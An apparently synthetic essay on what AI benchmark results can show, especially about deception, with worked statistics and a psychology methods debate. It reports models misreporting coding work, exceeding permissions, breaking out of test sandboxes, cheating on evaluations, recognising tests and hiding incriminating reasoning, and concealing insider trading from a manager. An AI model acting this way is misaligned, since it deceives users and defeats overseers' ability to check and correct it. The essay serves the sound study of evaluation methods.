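# What benchmark results can show about the properties of an AI model

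## Benchmark scores and the claims made from them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or scenarios with a rule for scoring an AI model's answers. Developers and outside researchers use benchmarks to compare models, to help decide whether a model is fit for release, and to support statements about the model, such as that it reasons well or does not deceive its users. (Deception here means causing, or trying to cause, a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Whether it requires intent is disputed.) A statement of this kind, made in ordinary language, is a verbal claim. Many verbal claims appear in system cards, the long documents on testing and safeguards that developers publish alongside a new model. These claims usually cover far more situations than the test did, and it is difficult to work out how far beyond the tested situations the result can support them.

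### How a score arises

To produce a benchmark score, someone picks the items, the model answers them, a judge decides whether each answer counts as a failure, and the developer averages the marks. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. If a model gives 1,000 answers and the judge finds 30 of them deceptive, the failure rate is 3%. The score depends on the choices people make at every stage.

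The choice of test items limits the claims that a score can support. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often a model misreports its own work at the end of a coding task, for example by reporting a check that it never ran. OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that tend to draw out dishonesty, and it tells readers not to expect the same rates in ordinary use. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for finding failures, but the resulting rate is not the share of ordinary conversations in which the model deceives someone. A critic who quoted it that way would be overreaching as much as a developer who announced that a model never lies.

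A score also depends on the settings in which the model is tested. OpenAI ran several models in simulated workplace software, where they could send messages or make purchases, and counted unintended outcomes such as leaked data or unauthorised payments. It ran the tests with and without a written policy on when the model must ask the user for approval. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an overall bad-outcome rate of 18.8% without the policy and 8.0% with it.

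The judge's scoring rule can matter even more. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks and estimated how long a task, in human working time, the model could complete half the time. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, reports an estimate of about 11.3 hours if runs in which the model broke the rules count as failures, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not regard any of its figures as a robust measurement.

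Averaging can also obscure differences between types of bad outcome. Without the approval policy, Astra's overall rate of bad outcomes in the workplace tests was 3.4%, but the rate was 6.8% for unauthorised transactions and 0.0% for destructive actions. Someone who plans to let the model spend money needs to know the rate for unauthorised transactions.

### What developers have claimed

In the Astra card, OpenAI states that "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". An aligned model is, roughly, one that acts as its developers and users intend. OpenAI presents this claim beside a result from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI tasks in Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. On deception, OpenAI reports that Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, which required a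 web search but provided no search tool, Sol failed to admit the problem ten times as often as Astra.

On its launch page, OpenAI went further and called Astra "our most aligned model". It cited a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The card lists 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort on what seems to be the same test, so the two figures probably reflect different settings. OpenAI also cautions in the card that a rate of zero on this test does not establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority in real use.

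Calling a model "better aligned" compares it with other models but does not establish how much risk it poses. According to the third-party summary *Section 4a*, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in the model's card as the best-aligned model it had released so far, "by a significant margin", and also as probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

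Other claims are about absolute levels. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI conceded that misaligned behaviour had become more common than in earlier models but added that "the absolute number remains low". Transformer quotes that sentence alongside the measured rate, which is 0.00251, or about 1 in 400. The figure comes from a deployment simulation, in which researchers take real past tasks and let the new model respond in place of the old one. It is the share of coding tasks in which Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day would have about 25 such incidents. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the incidents do, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

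Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Two months later, Anthropic gave a similar assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The article also reports that Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model confined. Most of the scenarios had no solution except escape. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic bases its assessment of "low" risk on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing as well as on these results, so a reader has to ask how much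 each kind of evidence supports the claim.

Some published claims stay much closer to the data. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that the model has the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, a set of roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). Because the claim is about scores on a named test, anyone with the full table of results could check it.

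### Four statistical terms

A model's number of failures may well change a little when it is run again on the same items, because models usually choose their words partly at random. A different selection of items would also change the number. Statistical methods exist to distinguish such differences from real ones, and system cards use some of their vocabulary. OpenAI describes a drop in Astra's score on hateful image requests as "not statistically significant", and Anthropic describes a slightly lower score for Opus 5.5 on election integrity as "within the margin of error". But only 16% of the studies in a review of 445 benchmarks used statistical methods when they compared models, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025).

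A statistical hypothesis is a statement about a numerical quantity in a specified population that data can support or undermine. The null hypothesis is the one researchers try to reject with a significance test, and it is usually that there is no difference. For two models, it might be that both deceive at the same rate over all scenarios of a given kind.

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and ten tosses give nine heads. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, 22 have at least nine heads or at least nine tails. A fair coin makes every sequence equally likely, so the p-value is 22/1,024, or about 0.02. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The calculation assumes that the coin is fair, so 0.02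 is not the probability that it is fair.

A confidence interval is a range of values for the true rate that fit the data reasonably well. If a judge finds 10 deceptive answers among 100, the observed rate is 10% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to about 18%. With 100 deceptive answers among 1,000, the observed rate is still 10%, but the interval narrows to about 8% to 12%. Both calculations assume that the answers are independent. The "95%" means that if the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

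The likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the result under one by its probability under the other. Suppose a model gives 20 answers and none is deceptive. If the model never deceives, that result is certain. If it deceives in 10% of cases, the probability of the result is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.12. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 0.12, or about 8, in favour of the model that never deceives. If the rival hypothesis is instead a deception rate of 1%, the same result has a probability of about 0.82 and the ratio falls to 1.2, which is almost no evidence. The strength of a test result therefore depends on which hypothesis it is meant to rule out.

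### Three steps from a score to a broad claim

These tools all deal with chance and can't show whether the items resemble the situations that matter or whether the judge counted the right thing. To get from "the judge found no deceptive answers on these items" to "this model does not deceive people", a developer has to make three further inferences, any of which can fail even if the other two hold.

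**Generalizing to untested items.** A model may pass every scenario in a benchmark and fail on one the benchmark doesn't include. The Oxford Internet Institute gives the example of a model that does well on short, primary-school arithmetic questions but fails when someone slightly changes the numbers or wording. OpenAI is cautious about its zero result for a similar reason. Its test involved two pieces of planted infrastructure and some unusually hard hacking challenges, so it offers limited evidence about other tasks. Statistical methods can generalize a result from one set of items to a larger set if the items are something like a random sample of the larger set. OpenAI picked its challenges for their difficulty, so they are not a random sample of what users ask for.

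Honesty is a construct, a property that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute, a high mark on multiple-choice medical exams might lead people to credit a model with a doctor's expertise, although exams are a small part of what doctors do. About half of the benchmarks in the institute's review aimed to measure abstract ideas such as harmlessness without clearly defining them. Deception is also hard to measure. In OpenAI's test with the missing search tool, a model fails if its final message does not acknowledge the problem. A careless model could fail without trying to mislead anyone, and a model that passes might still mislead users about something else.

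The method of judging can also create a gap between a score and the claim made from it. For the Codex simulation, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning rather than a change in conduct, though it is hard to say how much, if any.

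Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder, in part because models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, found so much evaluation awareness in the model that it did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, except Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

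Test conditions can also make a model look worse than it is in practice. OpenAI ran its deception tests without the standard instructions its products include to discourage deception, so users of those products may encounter less of it than the tests suggest.

### An invented test

Published results have complications that make it hard to isolate any one inference, so an invented case with simple numbers is easier to work through.

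A developer wants to know whether its new model deceives users. Its staff write 50 templates, each describing a situation in which a false answer would be convenient. In one, an assistant has failed to finish a job and the user asks whether it is done. The staff then make ten variants of each template by changing details such as the names, the line of business and the phrasing of the request, which gives 500 scenarios.

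The new model and its predecessor each answer all 500 scenarios once. A judge then marks each answer as deceptive or not. The judge finds no deceptive answers from the new model and 4 from its predecessor, so their failure rates are 0% and 0.8%. Based on this result, the developer writes in its system card, "The new model does not deceive users."

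## Turning a sentence about a model into a testable hypothesis

The developer in the invented test found 0 deceptive answers in 500 and claims, "The new model does not deceive users." Readers can't judge how well the result supports this claim until they know what the claim rules out. The developer might mean that the model will never deceive anyone, that it does so very rarely, or that it has something like an honest character. The claim can't be tested statistically as written, because it doesn't specify a quantity, such as a failure rate, or the population that quantity describes.

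Psychologists have the same difficulty because they usually state their theories in words and test them with numbers. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* uses the example "stress impairs memory performance", which doesn't specify the kind of stress, how to measure memory or how large the effect should be. If memory gets worse under stress, the researcher has the expected result, and if it gets better, she can suggest that stress sharpened people's focus. The claim that a model "does not deceive" is just as vague. When someone finds a false answer, the developer can call it an honest mistake or decide that the scenario was too artificial to count.

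### Yarkoni's argument

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni gives the most detailed account of the problem in *The generalizability crisis*. His argument has four premises.

1. Anyone who states a hypothesis in words implicitly defines a set of admissible observations, meaning all the situations in which a measurement would bear on the hypothesis.
2. A statistical procedure, together with the design of the study, defines a set of its own: the observations to which its results extend.
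3. The test informs the verbal hypothesis only if the two sets roughly match.
4. In psychology, they often don't.

If the premises are true, the statistics reported with many verbal claims in psychology give those claims little support. A researcher who finds a mismatch between a claim and its test can reword the claim or change the test. Otherwise, she has to accept that the test has no meaningful bearing on the claim.

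The first three premises are hard to reject because they amount to requiring that a test be about the same thing as the claim. The fourth is factual, and Yarkoni later softened it. In the preprint's abstract, he wrote that "most" statistical tests in psychology fail the condition, and in the published version, *The generalizability crisis* (2020), that "many applications" of statistical inference do. Neither statement settles whether AI benchmarks fail it, which requires comparing the two sets for each claim.

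Yarkoni shows how a mismatch arises with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. They are slower when the word spells a different colour. A simple statistical model of their response times is:

response time = β₀ + β₁ × condition + error

Here "condition" is 0 when the word and the ink agree and 1 when they conflict, β₀ is the average time when they agree, and β₁ is the slowdown. The trouble is that this model has no place for people. It treats 200 trials from one person and one trial from each of 200 people as the same kind of evidence, although some people are consistently faster than others and some suffer more from the conflict. A better model gives each person two adjustments, u₀ for general speed and u₁ for sensitivity to the conflict:

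response time = (β₀ + u₀) + (β₁ + u₁) × condition + error

Yarkoni simulated 20 experiments, each with 20 new participants who did 200 trials each, and analysed them both ways. The simple model's confidence intervals were far too narrow. For any one experiment, most of the estimates from the other 19 fell outside its 95% interval. The second model's intervals were about the right width. The simple model would do for someone who cared only about the 20 people in one experiment. It fails because researchers want to draw conclusions about people in general, and the calculation leaves out the variation between them.

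A researcher who wants a conclusion to hold for other stimuli, instructions or laboratories, as well as other people, has to allow for variation in all of them. Yarkoni's main example is verbal overshadowing, the finding that witnesses who describe a culprit's face in words later recognise it less well. A replication project tested over 2,000 participants at 31 sites and reported a "robust" effect, but every participant saw the same video of the same culprit. Yarkoni reanalysed most of the data and added an assumed amount of variation between videos, smaller than the variation the project had found between sites. The 95% interval then included effects in the opposite direction. He had to assume the amount because nobody can estimate variation between videos from one video. The reanalysis therefore doesn't show that the effect is absent, but it does show that testing many participants doesn't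 make up for using only one video.

### Fast and slow generalization

Yarkoni opens the preprint with an old joke. Three scientists on a train into Scotland see a black sheep in a field. The astronomer concludes that Scottish sheep are black, and the physicist corrects him, saying that some are. The mathematician says only that Scotland contains at least one sheep with at least one black side.

The astronomer generalizes fast, assuming that what he has observed holds in all similar-looking situations until someone finds an exception. A slow generalizer assumes that a result holds only in conditions very close to the ones tested, and widens the claim as new studies vary those conditions. In one of Yarkoni's examples, researchers exposed people to words about cleanliness and then asked them to judge moral dilemmas. A fast generalizer concludes that "cleanliness reduces the severity of moral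 judgments", while a slow one reports only that 40 particular words affected the ratings that Plymouth undergraduates gave to 6 particular dilemmas. Yarkoni thinks a few hundred studies might eventually justify the broader claim.

The invented developer has generalized quickly. The mathematician would say, "In one run of 500 scenarios, which our staff wrote from 50 templates, our judge marked none of the new model's answers as deceptive." The claim "does not deceive users" covers many more situations, including long conversations, users who press the model for a particular answer, and tools and instructions that other companies will add after release. The mix of situations also differs, because the staff wrote only scenarios in which a false answer would be convenient, and those may be uncommon in real use.

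A confidence interval that treats the 500 answers as independent doesn't account for their grouping into 50 families of ten, just as the simple Stroop model doesn't account for which responses came from the same person.

A developer who generalized more slowly would widen the claim in stages. She might have outsiders write new templates, then lengthen the conversations, then replace the judge, extending the claim each time the result held. This is expensive, and may not be worth the money for a minor property. But when the claim is about a product, generalizing quickly leaves its users to discover the exceptions.

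Critics can also generalize too quickly. The judge marked 4 of the old model's 500 answers as deceptive. If the judge was right, the old model can deceive. "The old model deceives its users" is a broader claim, and testing it also requires specifying what it means and which conversations it covers.

### Five readings of one sentence

Linguists call a sentence like "The new model does not deceive users" a generic, a general claim without a word such as "always", "usually" or "rarely". *Generics in science communication*, a study of how people interpret research conclusions, distinguishes bare generics such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" from past-tense claims and from claims hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". "The new model did not deceive in these 500 scenarios" describes the data and needs no further inference, provided that the judge made no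 mistakes. The present-tense version extends beyond the data, but a reader can't tell how far.

The table lists five things the developer could mean. Each row uses whatever definition of "deception" the developer has adopted. Definitions differ between tests, and using a different definition can change the count.

| Reading | Statistical hypothesis | Target population | What would refute it | Can a finite sample establish it? |
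|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never deceives | The rate of deception is exactly 0 | Every conversation that users will have with the released model | One confirmed deception | No |
| It deceives below a stated rate | The rate is below, say, 1 in 1,000 conversations | Conversations of a specified kind | More deceptions in a sample than that rate can plausibly produce | Yes, at a stated confidence level |
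| It deceives less than its predecessor | The new model's rate is lower than the old model's | The same kinds of conversation for both models | A large comparison in which the new model deceives as often or more often | Yes, at a stated confidence level |
| It has no disposition to deceive | None agreed | Situations that would bring the disposition out, including some that may never arise in use | Repeated deception where a false answer is convenient, but not in matched situations where it isn't | No |
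| It cannot deceive | None agreed | All possible inputs and settings | One deception under any circumstances | No |

The claim that the model never deceives has a clear statistical form, but testing can't establish it. Suppose the model deceives in 1 of every 10,000 scenarios like those in the test. It would still have about a 95% chance (0.9999^500) of getting through 500 scenarios without a failure. A larger test would help against that particular rate, but for any finite number of clean answers, some nonzero rate is low enough to make the result unsurprising. The exception is a population small enough to test completely. The developer can establish that the judge found no deception in one run of the 500 scenarios, because she has looked at all 500 answers.

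If the hypothesis is that a model deceives below a stated rate, a single failure does not refute it, so the developer has to decide in advance how many failures would. If the predecessor's rate on such scenarios were 1 in 1,000, a run of 500 independent answers would contain four or more failures only about 0.2% of the time. Four failures therefore count heavily against the claim that the predecessor deceives in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such scenarios. The developer also has to specify whether the rate is per answer or per conversation, because a model that deceives once in every 1,000 answers will do so in about 2% of 20-answer conversations, if the failures are independent.

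The comparison with the predecessor is in some ways the easiest claim to test, because both models can be given the same scenarios and scored by the same judge. Unusually tempting scenarios, for example, would tempt both models. But using the same test only protects the comparison from flaws that affect both models equally. If the new model recognises tests more often than the old one, it could look more honest without being so.

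**No disposition to deceive.** A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under the right circumstances. A wine glass kept in a padded box is fragile even if it never breaks. Similarly, a model with a tendency to deceive might deceive no one in a year of use only because nothing triggered the tendency. Testers can try to create the circumstances, as the invented test does by making false answers convenient. To turn the claim into a statistical hypothesis, they could write a second set of scenarios, identical except that the truth is equally convenient, and compare the rates. But they would still have to decide which temptations count, how strong they may be and what rate amounts to a disposition. People call a friend honest who has told a few lies, but researchers have no accepted threshold for a language model. Those who think deception requires intent will also want evidence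 of intent.

The last reading is that the model **cannot** deceive, whatever the input. A failure rate is an average over situations, but this claim covers every situation, including inputs that nobody has thought of. Testing a sample of inputs can't establish it without strong assumptions about the inputs left out. An argument about how the system works might support the claim, but it is hard to see what that argument would be for a model that can write any sentence. The claim is already false for a model that bluffs successfully when asked to play a liar in a game.

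The second reading is the useful one for most release decisions, because a company can multiply a rate by the number of conversations and weigh the expected harm. The comparison helps when the company is choosing between keeping the old model and replacing it. If a single deception could be catastrophic, an average rate over ordinary conversations is a poor guide, and decision-makers have to ask about the model's dispositions, even though there is no agreed way to put that question in statistical terms.

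### Does a test have to generalize at all?

Daniel Lakens, another psychologist, reviewed Yarkoni's paper for the journal and posted his review online. He thinks Yarkoni has the scientific process backwards. On his account, researchers first propose that cleanliness softens moral judgment, then derive a prediction and test it, rather than inferring the claim from their data. Since they aren't generalizing from a sample, the sample needn't represent everything the theory covers. Lakens cites the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, who denied that any number of observations can prove a theory.

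The developer could describe her own work as testing a hypothesis. She proposed that the model does not deceive and predicted that none of its 500 answers would be deceptive, and her prediction was correct.

Yarkoni, in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)*, answers that this is not valid deduction. A failed prediction can refute a theory, at least if the researcher's background assumptions hold. A successful one can't prove it, because other theories may predict the same thing. His parody runs: if God loves us all, the sky should be blue; the sky is blue; therefore God loves us all. The argument becomes valid if the first step reads "if, and only if", but then the first step is false, since the sky has other reasons to be blue. He ends up with a weaker version that he thinks psychologists can defend:

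- The result would be unlikely unless the theory were true.
- The result occurred.
- So the theory is probably true.

(The conclusion also depends on how plausible the theory was beforehand, which this version leaves out.) The argument now depends on its first line, which for the invented test is true against some rival hypotheses and false against others. If the model deceived in 1% of such scenarios, the probability of a clean run of 500 would be about 0.7%, so the result would be unlikely. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability would be about 61%. If the model deceives only in long conversations, which the test doesn't contain, a clean run is certain however often it deceives in them. To decide whether the first line holds, the developer has to ask which conversations the 500 scenarios represent. She still faces this question of generalizing from a sample even though she stated her hypothesis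 first.

Lakens also argues that researchers repeat studies in new settings to make their tests harder to pass, not to build up a generalization. Yarkoni replies that nobody can tell how hard a statistical test is to pass without knowing which population it refers to. Paul Meehl had complained in 1967 that psychologists' tests were mostly too easy.

Whoever is right about psychology, Lakens's objection is little help to a developer deciding whether to release a model. She has to predict what will happen in next month's conversations using only this month's answers. Lakens quotes a passage in which Popper denies that successful predictions can make a theory even "probable". A developer who accepted that couldn't treat a test that found no deception as a reason to expect honest answers after release. Popper's approach does suit people who are trying to break a model, because one confirmed deception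 is enough to refute the claim that the model never deceives.

### Can anyone list the relevant situations?

Lakens also worries that almost anything could affect a result, so a researcher who tried to allow for all of it would be too uncertain to learn anything. Yarkoni agrees that this would be crazy and says he never asked for it. He says researchers can narrow their claims rather than run larger studies. He would like to see titles such as "Transient manipulation of self-reported anger influences small hypothetical charitable donations", and he supports a proposal that researchers state the limits within which they expect their findings to hold. He refuses to give a general list of the sources of variation a researcher must allow for, because he argues that they depend on what she wants to conclude.

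Narrowing a claim to fit the evidence works better for a research paper than for a product. A psychologist who does this only makes her claim somewhat less interesting. A developer can accurately report "no deceptive answers in 500 scenarios from our staff", but people will still use the released model in other ways. The release determines which uses the evidence needs to cover, however narrow the claim in the system card is. For the evidence to support the release, she would have to test more widely or restrict the release, for instance to the kinds of task she has tested.

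In *There is no generalizability crisis*, Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022) say that researchers have two established ways to evaluate generalizability. They can look for evidence that supports a hypothesis (confirmation) or try to refute it (falsification). Lakens, Tunç and Tunç argue that Yarkoni rejects both and substitutes a third method. In their view, this method can't work because psychological concepts are hypothetical, nobody can define every way to measure one, and a concept is more than the sum of its measurements.

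How much this objection matters depends on how the claim about the model is read. To test a claim about how often the model is honest in use, the developer needs a description of the conversations it will have, not every conceivable measure of honesty. Records of past use can supply a rough description. OpenAI's deployment simulation attempts this by replaying real past tasks with a new model. It can miss new kinds of use, but the developer can describe and partly measure that gap. The objection is much stronger against the claim that the model has "no disposition to deceive", because that claim is about a hypothetical property, and no list of scenarios covers everything people mean by it.

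### What precise wording leaves unsolved

Maniadis (2021) doubts that replacing verbal hypotheses, which are Yarkoni's focus, with mathematical ones would solve the problems of generalizability. Most theories in experimental economics are already mathematical, with explicit assumptions about preferences and beliefs, and he argues from that field's experience that these problems don't stem directly from a lack of formal language. The worry about generalizability is also older than Yarkoni's paper. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* traces it to an earlier crisis in social psychology, when Epstein warned that even a repeatable result was unlikely to hold up under minor changes in the stimuli.

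This objection is a useful warning for the developer. Replacing "does not deceive" with "deceives in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations" improves her claim by making it refutable, but it doesn't make her test scenarios any more like her users' conversations. The precise number could even mislead readers into thinking she had accounted for the difference between the two.

Another commentary, *Observing effects in various contexts won’t give us general psychological theories* (2021), questions whether adding settings is the right remedy. It argues that generalization comes from a theory that explains what the observations have in common, and that observations from many settings can't replace such a theory. It adds that the past is an especially poor guide in psychology because people behave differently once they know more.

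This objection applies better to a release decision than the others do. A good explanation of why a model answers honestly would give a developer reason to be confident about situations she hasn't tested, including those too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Without one, she can still use a sample of real conversations to estimate how often the model answers honestly, and that may be enough while the model and its use stay much the same. Once she retrains the model or gives it new tools, the old sample comes from a different population, so she needs either a new sample or a reason to think the change doesn't affect honesty.

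## What a significance test says about such a claim

In the invented test, the judge found no deceptive answers in 500 from the new model and 4 in 500 from its predecessor. Researchers usually run a significance test to check whether a gap like this could be due to chance. People often misread the result, taking "no significant difference" to mean that the models are equally honest, or a significant difference to prove something much broader, such as "the new model does not deceive". The calculations here treat the 500 scenarios as independent, but the scenarios come from only 50 templates, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

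### Four failures against none

Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, takes the total of four deceptive answers as given. If both models deceive at the same rate (the null hypothesis), each of the four was about as likely to come from one model as from the other. The probability that all four came from the old model is then close to that of four heads in a row, or 1/16. The exact figure is:

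(500 × 499 × 498 × 497) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997) ≈ 0.062

Four failures from the new model and none from the old would have been just as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is twice this probability, or about 0.12. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Both models answered the same scenarios, so a paired test is arguably a better choice. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper about a software library for comparing language models, recommends McNemar's exact test when the models got different marks on only a few scenarios. The test uses only those scenarios. Here there are four, all in the new model's favour, so the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. A chi-squared test without the usual correction for small counts gives about 0.045. A developer who chose her test after seeing the counts could therefore announce a significant improvement, which is a good reason to name the test beforehand.

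The non-significant result offers little reassurance, because the test was unlikely to detect a difference worth knowing about. When the new model has no failures, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the old model has at least six. Suppose the old model's true rate of deception in such scenarios is 0.8% and the new model's is zero. The old model would then have six or more failures in only about 21% of tests of this size. This probability of detecting a real difference is called the test's power. With 1,000 scenarios per model, the power would be about 81%.

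Failing to reject the null hypothesis therefore doesn't justify accepting it. PsyTeachR's *Equivalence Testing*, a chapter for psychology students, makes this point before introducing an alternative. A critic can't use the p-value of 0.12 to show that the new model is no improvement. Nor does a finding of "no significant difference" justify a developer in advertising a cheaper model as equally honest. OpenAI called a drop in one of Astra's scores "not statistically significant", but how reassuring that is depends on how large a drop the test could have detected.

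### Showing that two models are about the same

To support a claim that two models are about equally honest, a developer needs an equivalence test. She must first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, by considering the consequences. If users have 100,000 conversations a month of the kind tested, a difference of one percentage point means 1,000 extra deceptions a month, and she might decide that anything less isn't worth delaying a release. Someone else might insist on a tenth of a point. One point is generous here, because a new model that deceived in 1.7% of scenarios would count as equivalent to an old one that deceived in 0.8%.

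Next, she reverses the usual burden of proof by making a difference of at least one point the hypothesis to reject. She runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one of the hypothesis that the old model's deception rate is at least one point higher than the new model's, and one of the hypothesis that it is at least one point lower. If she can reject both, she may conclude that the difference is smaller than the one-point margin. She can get much the same answer by checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −1 and +1 point. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% at one end, or 10% in total.

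In the invented test, the 90% interval for the old model's rate minus the new model's runs from about 0.1 to about 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval would include zero. The developer can reject the hypothesis that the new model is at least one point worse, but not the hypothesis that the old model is at least one point worse. If the true deception rate were 1% for the old model and zero for the new one, the old model would still have four or fewer failures about 44% of the time. Her data therefore establish neither a difference nor equivalence within one point. If she only needs to show that the new model is less than one point worse than the old one, rejecting the first hypothesis is enough, and she can do that.

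With more data, a difference can be both significant and within the margin. Suppose each model had answered 10,000 scenarios and the counts were 0 and 80. The observed rates would be the same as before, but chance could not plausibly explain the gap, and the 90% interval would run from about 0.66 to 0.96 points, which is inside the margin. The developer could correctly report that the new model deceives significantly less often and that, by her own standard, the difference is too small to matter.

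All this depends on the developer fixing the margin before she sees the data. If she sees that her interval reaches 1.8 points and then chooses a margin of 2, the test is certain to pass, because she chose the margin to be wider than the interval. She can no longer quote the 5% error rate, which applies only when the margin is fixed in advance. If the system card reports the interval and not just that the models were "equivalent", a reader who suspects this can compare the interval with whatever difference he cares about, since the interval doesn't depend on the margin.

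### A deception study with a fixed margin

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, set a margin in advance. The study is about claims that deception is present, and it involved two models whose internals anyone can inspect, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In the experiments on concealment, Shkolnikov measured how strongly a model favoured a deceptive answer before it had chosen any answer:

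deceptive preference = P(deceptive answer) / [P(deceptive answer) + P(truthful answer)]

The equivalence margin was 0.05 on this scale, or five percentage points. Two conditions would count as equivalent only if the whole 95% interval for their difference lay within that margin, which is stricter than using the usual 90% interval.

In one experiment, Shkolnikov told the models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which they had chosen, their answers were spread over the ten options and changed when he asked again. Every run had the same text up to that point, so no particular choice existed for the models to lie about, though the changing answers might look like lies. When the prompt supplied a secret choice, the models put about 99.9% of their probability on it.

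In another experiment, the models read an equipment log and answered yes-or-no questions about it. A model picks its words partly at random, so it can give an answer that it rates as less likely. Shkolnikov's sampling settings left a false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, including some where the model had rated the true answer as more likely. A judge who counted false answers would have included these.

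The evidence for something closer to deception came from a simulated trading firm. A model playing a trader had acted on an insider tip, and its manager, Amy, was about to ask whether it had known beforehand. Shkolnikov varied whether Amy already knew. When she didn't, the preference for concealment was 33 points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. These differences depended heavily on how the questions were worded. They were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the questions were in a positive form, but only 8 and 1 when they were in a negative form. Qwen's one-point difference is smaller than the margin, but it counts as negligible only if the interval around it also fits inside the margin.

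Shkolnikov also compared prompts that gave the trader a motive to hide the tip with prompts that spelled out how to hide it. Spelling out the method raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When Shkolnikov let the models reason first but cut the reasoning off before it revealed the answer, the gaps were 36 and 29 points, several times the margin. However, this experiment was not preregistered, and Shkolnikov settled some of the analysis rules after data collection had begun. In the trading experiment, checks that the models had understood the payoffs also failed in the conditions that mattered, so the results can't show whether the models hid the tip for gain.

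These differences are far too large to dismiss, and they support the claim that what Amy knows affects how the models answer. Shkolnikov argues that they don't show that either model has a deceptive aim of its own, since the prompts or the training data could have supplied one. A follow-up on Amy's beliefs was inconclusive. A significant effect of Amy's knowledge isn't enough to conclude that "Gemma is deceptive", just as a significant improvement isn't enough for a developer to conclude that her model is honest.

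### What a significant difference leaves open

Suppose the judge had found 20 deceptive answers from the new model and 50 from the old. The p-value would be well below 0.001, but the new model would still have deceived in 4% of scenarios. The test would reject only the hypothesis that the two rates are equal. Almost every other pair of rates would remain possible, and very few of those pairs fit the statement "the new model does not deceive".

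In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, Meehl (1967) distinguishes a substantive theory, such as an account of how people learn, from the statistical hypothesis that a researcher derives from it, typically that one group will score higher than another. He argues that confirming the hypothesis is very weak support for the theory.

Two groups of people almost never have exactly the same average, because they differ in countless small ways whose effects would all have to cancel out. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, covering 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found that 91% of the pairs of variables were significantly related. A study with enough participants and good enough measurements will therefore nearly always find a difference in one direction or the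 other.

Meehl then imagines drawing a theory at random from one urn and an experiment at random from another, and calling the theory successful if the experimental group comes out higher. The theory has nothing to do with the experiment, yet it succeeds half the time. As studies become more precise, the chance of a significant result in the predicted direction rises towards 1/2 for a worthless theory and towards 1 for a true one. Such a result therefore favours the theory by a likelihood ratio of only about 2, even if the p-value is tiny. Meehl compares this to being impressed by a theory that correctly predicted rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days of the month.

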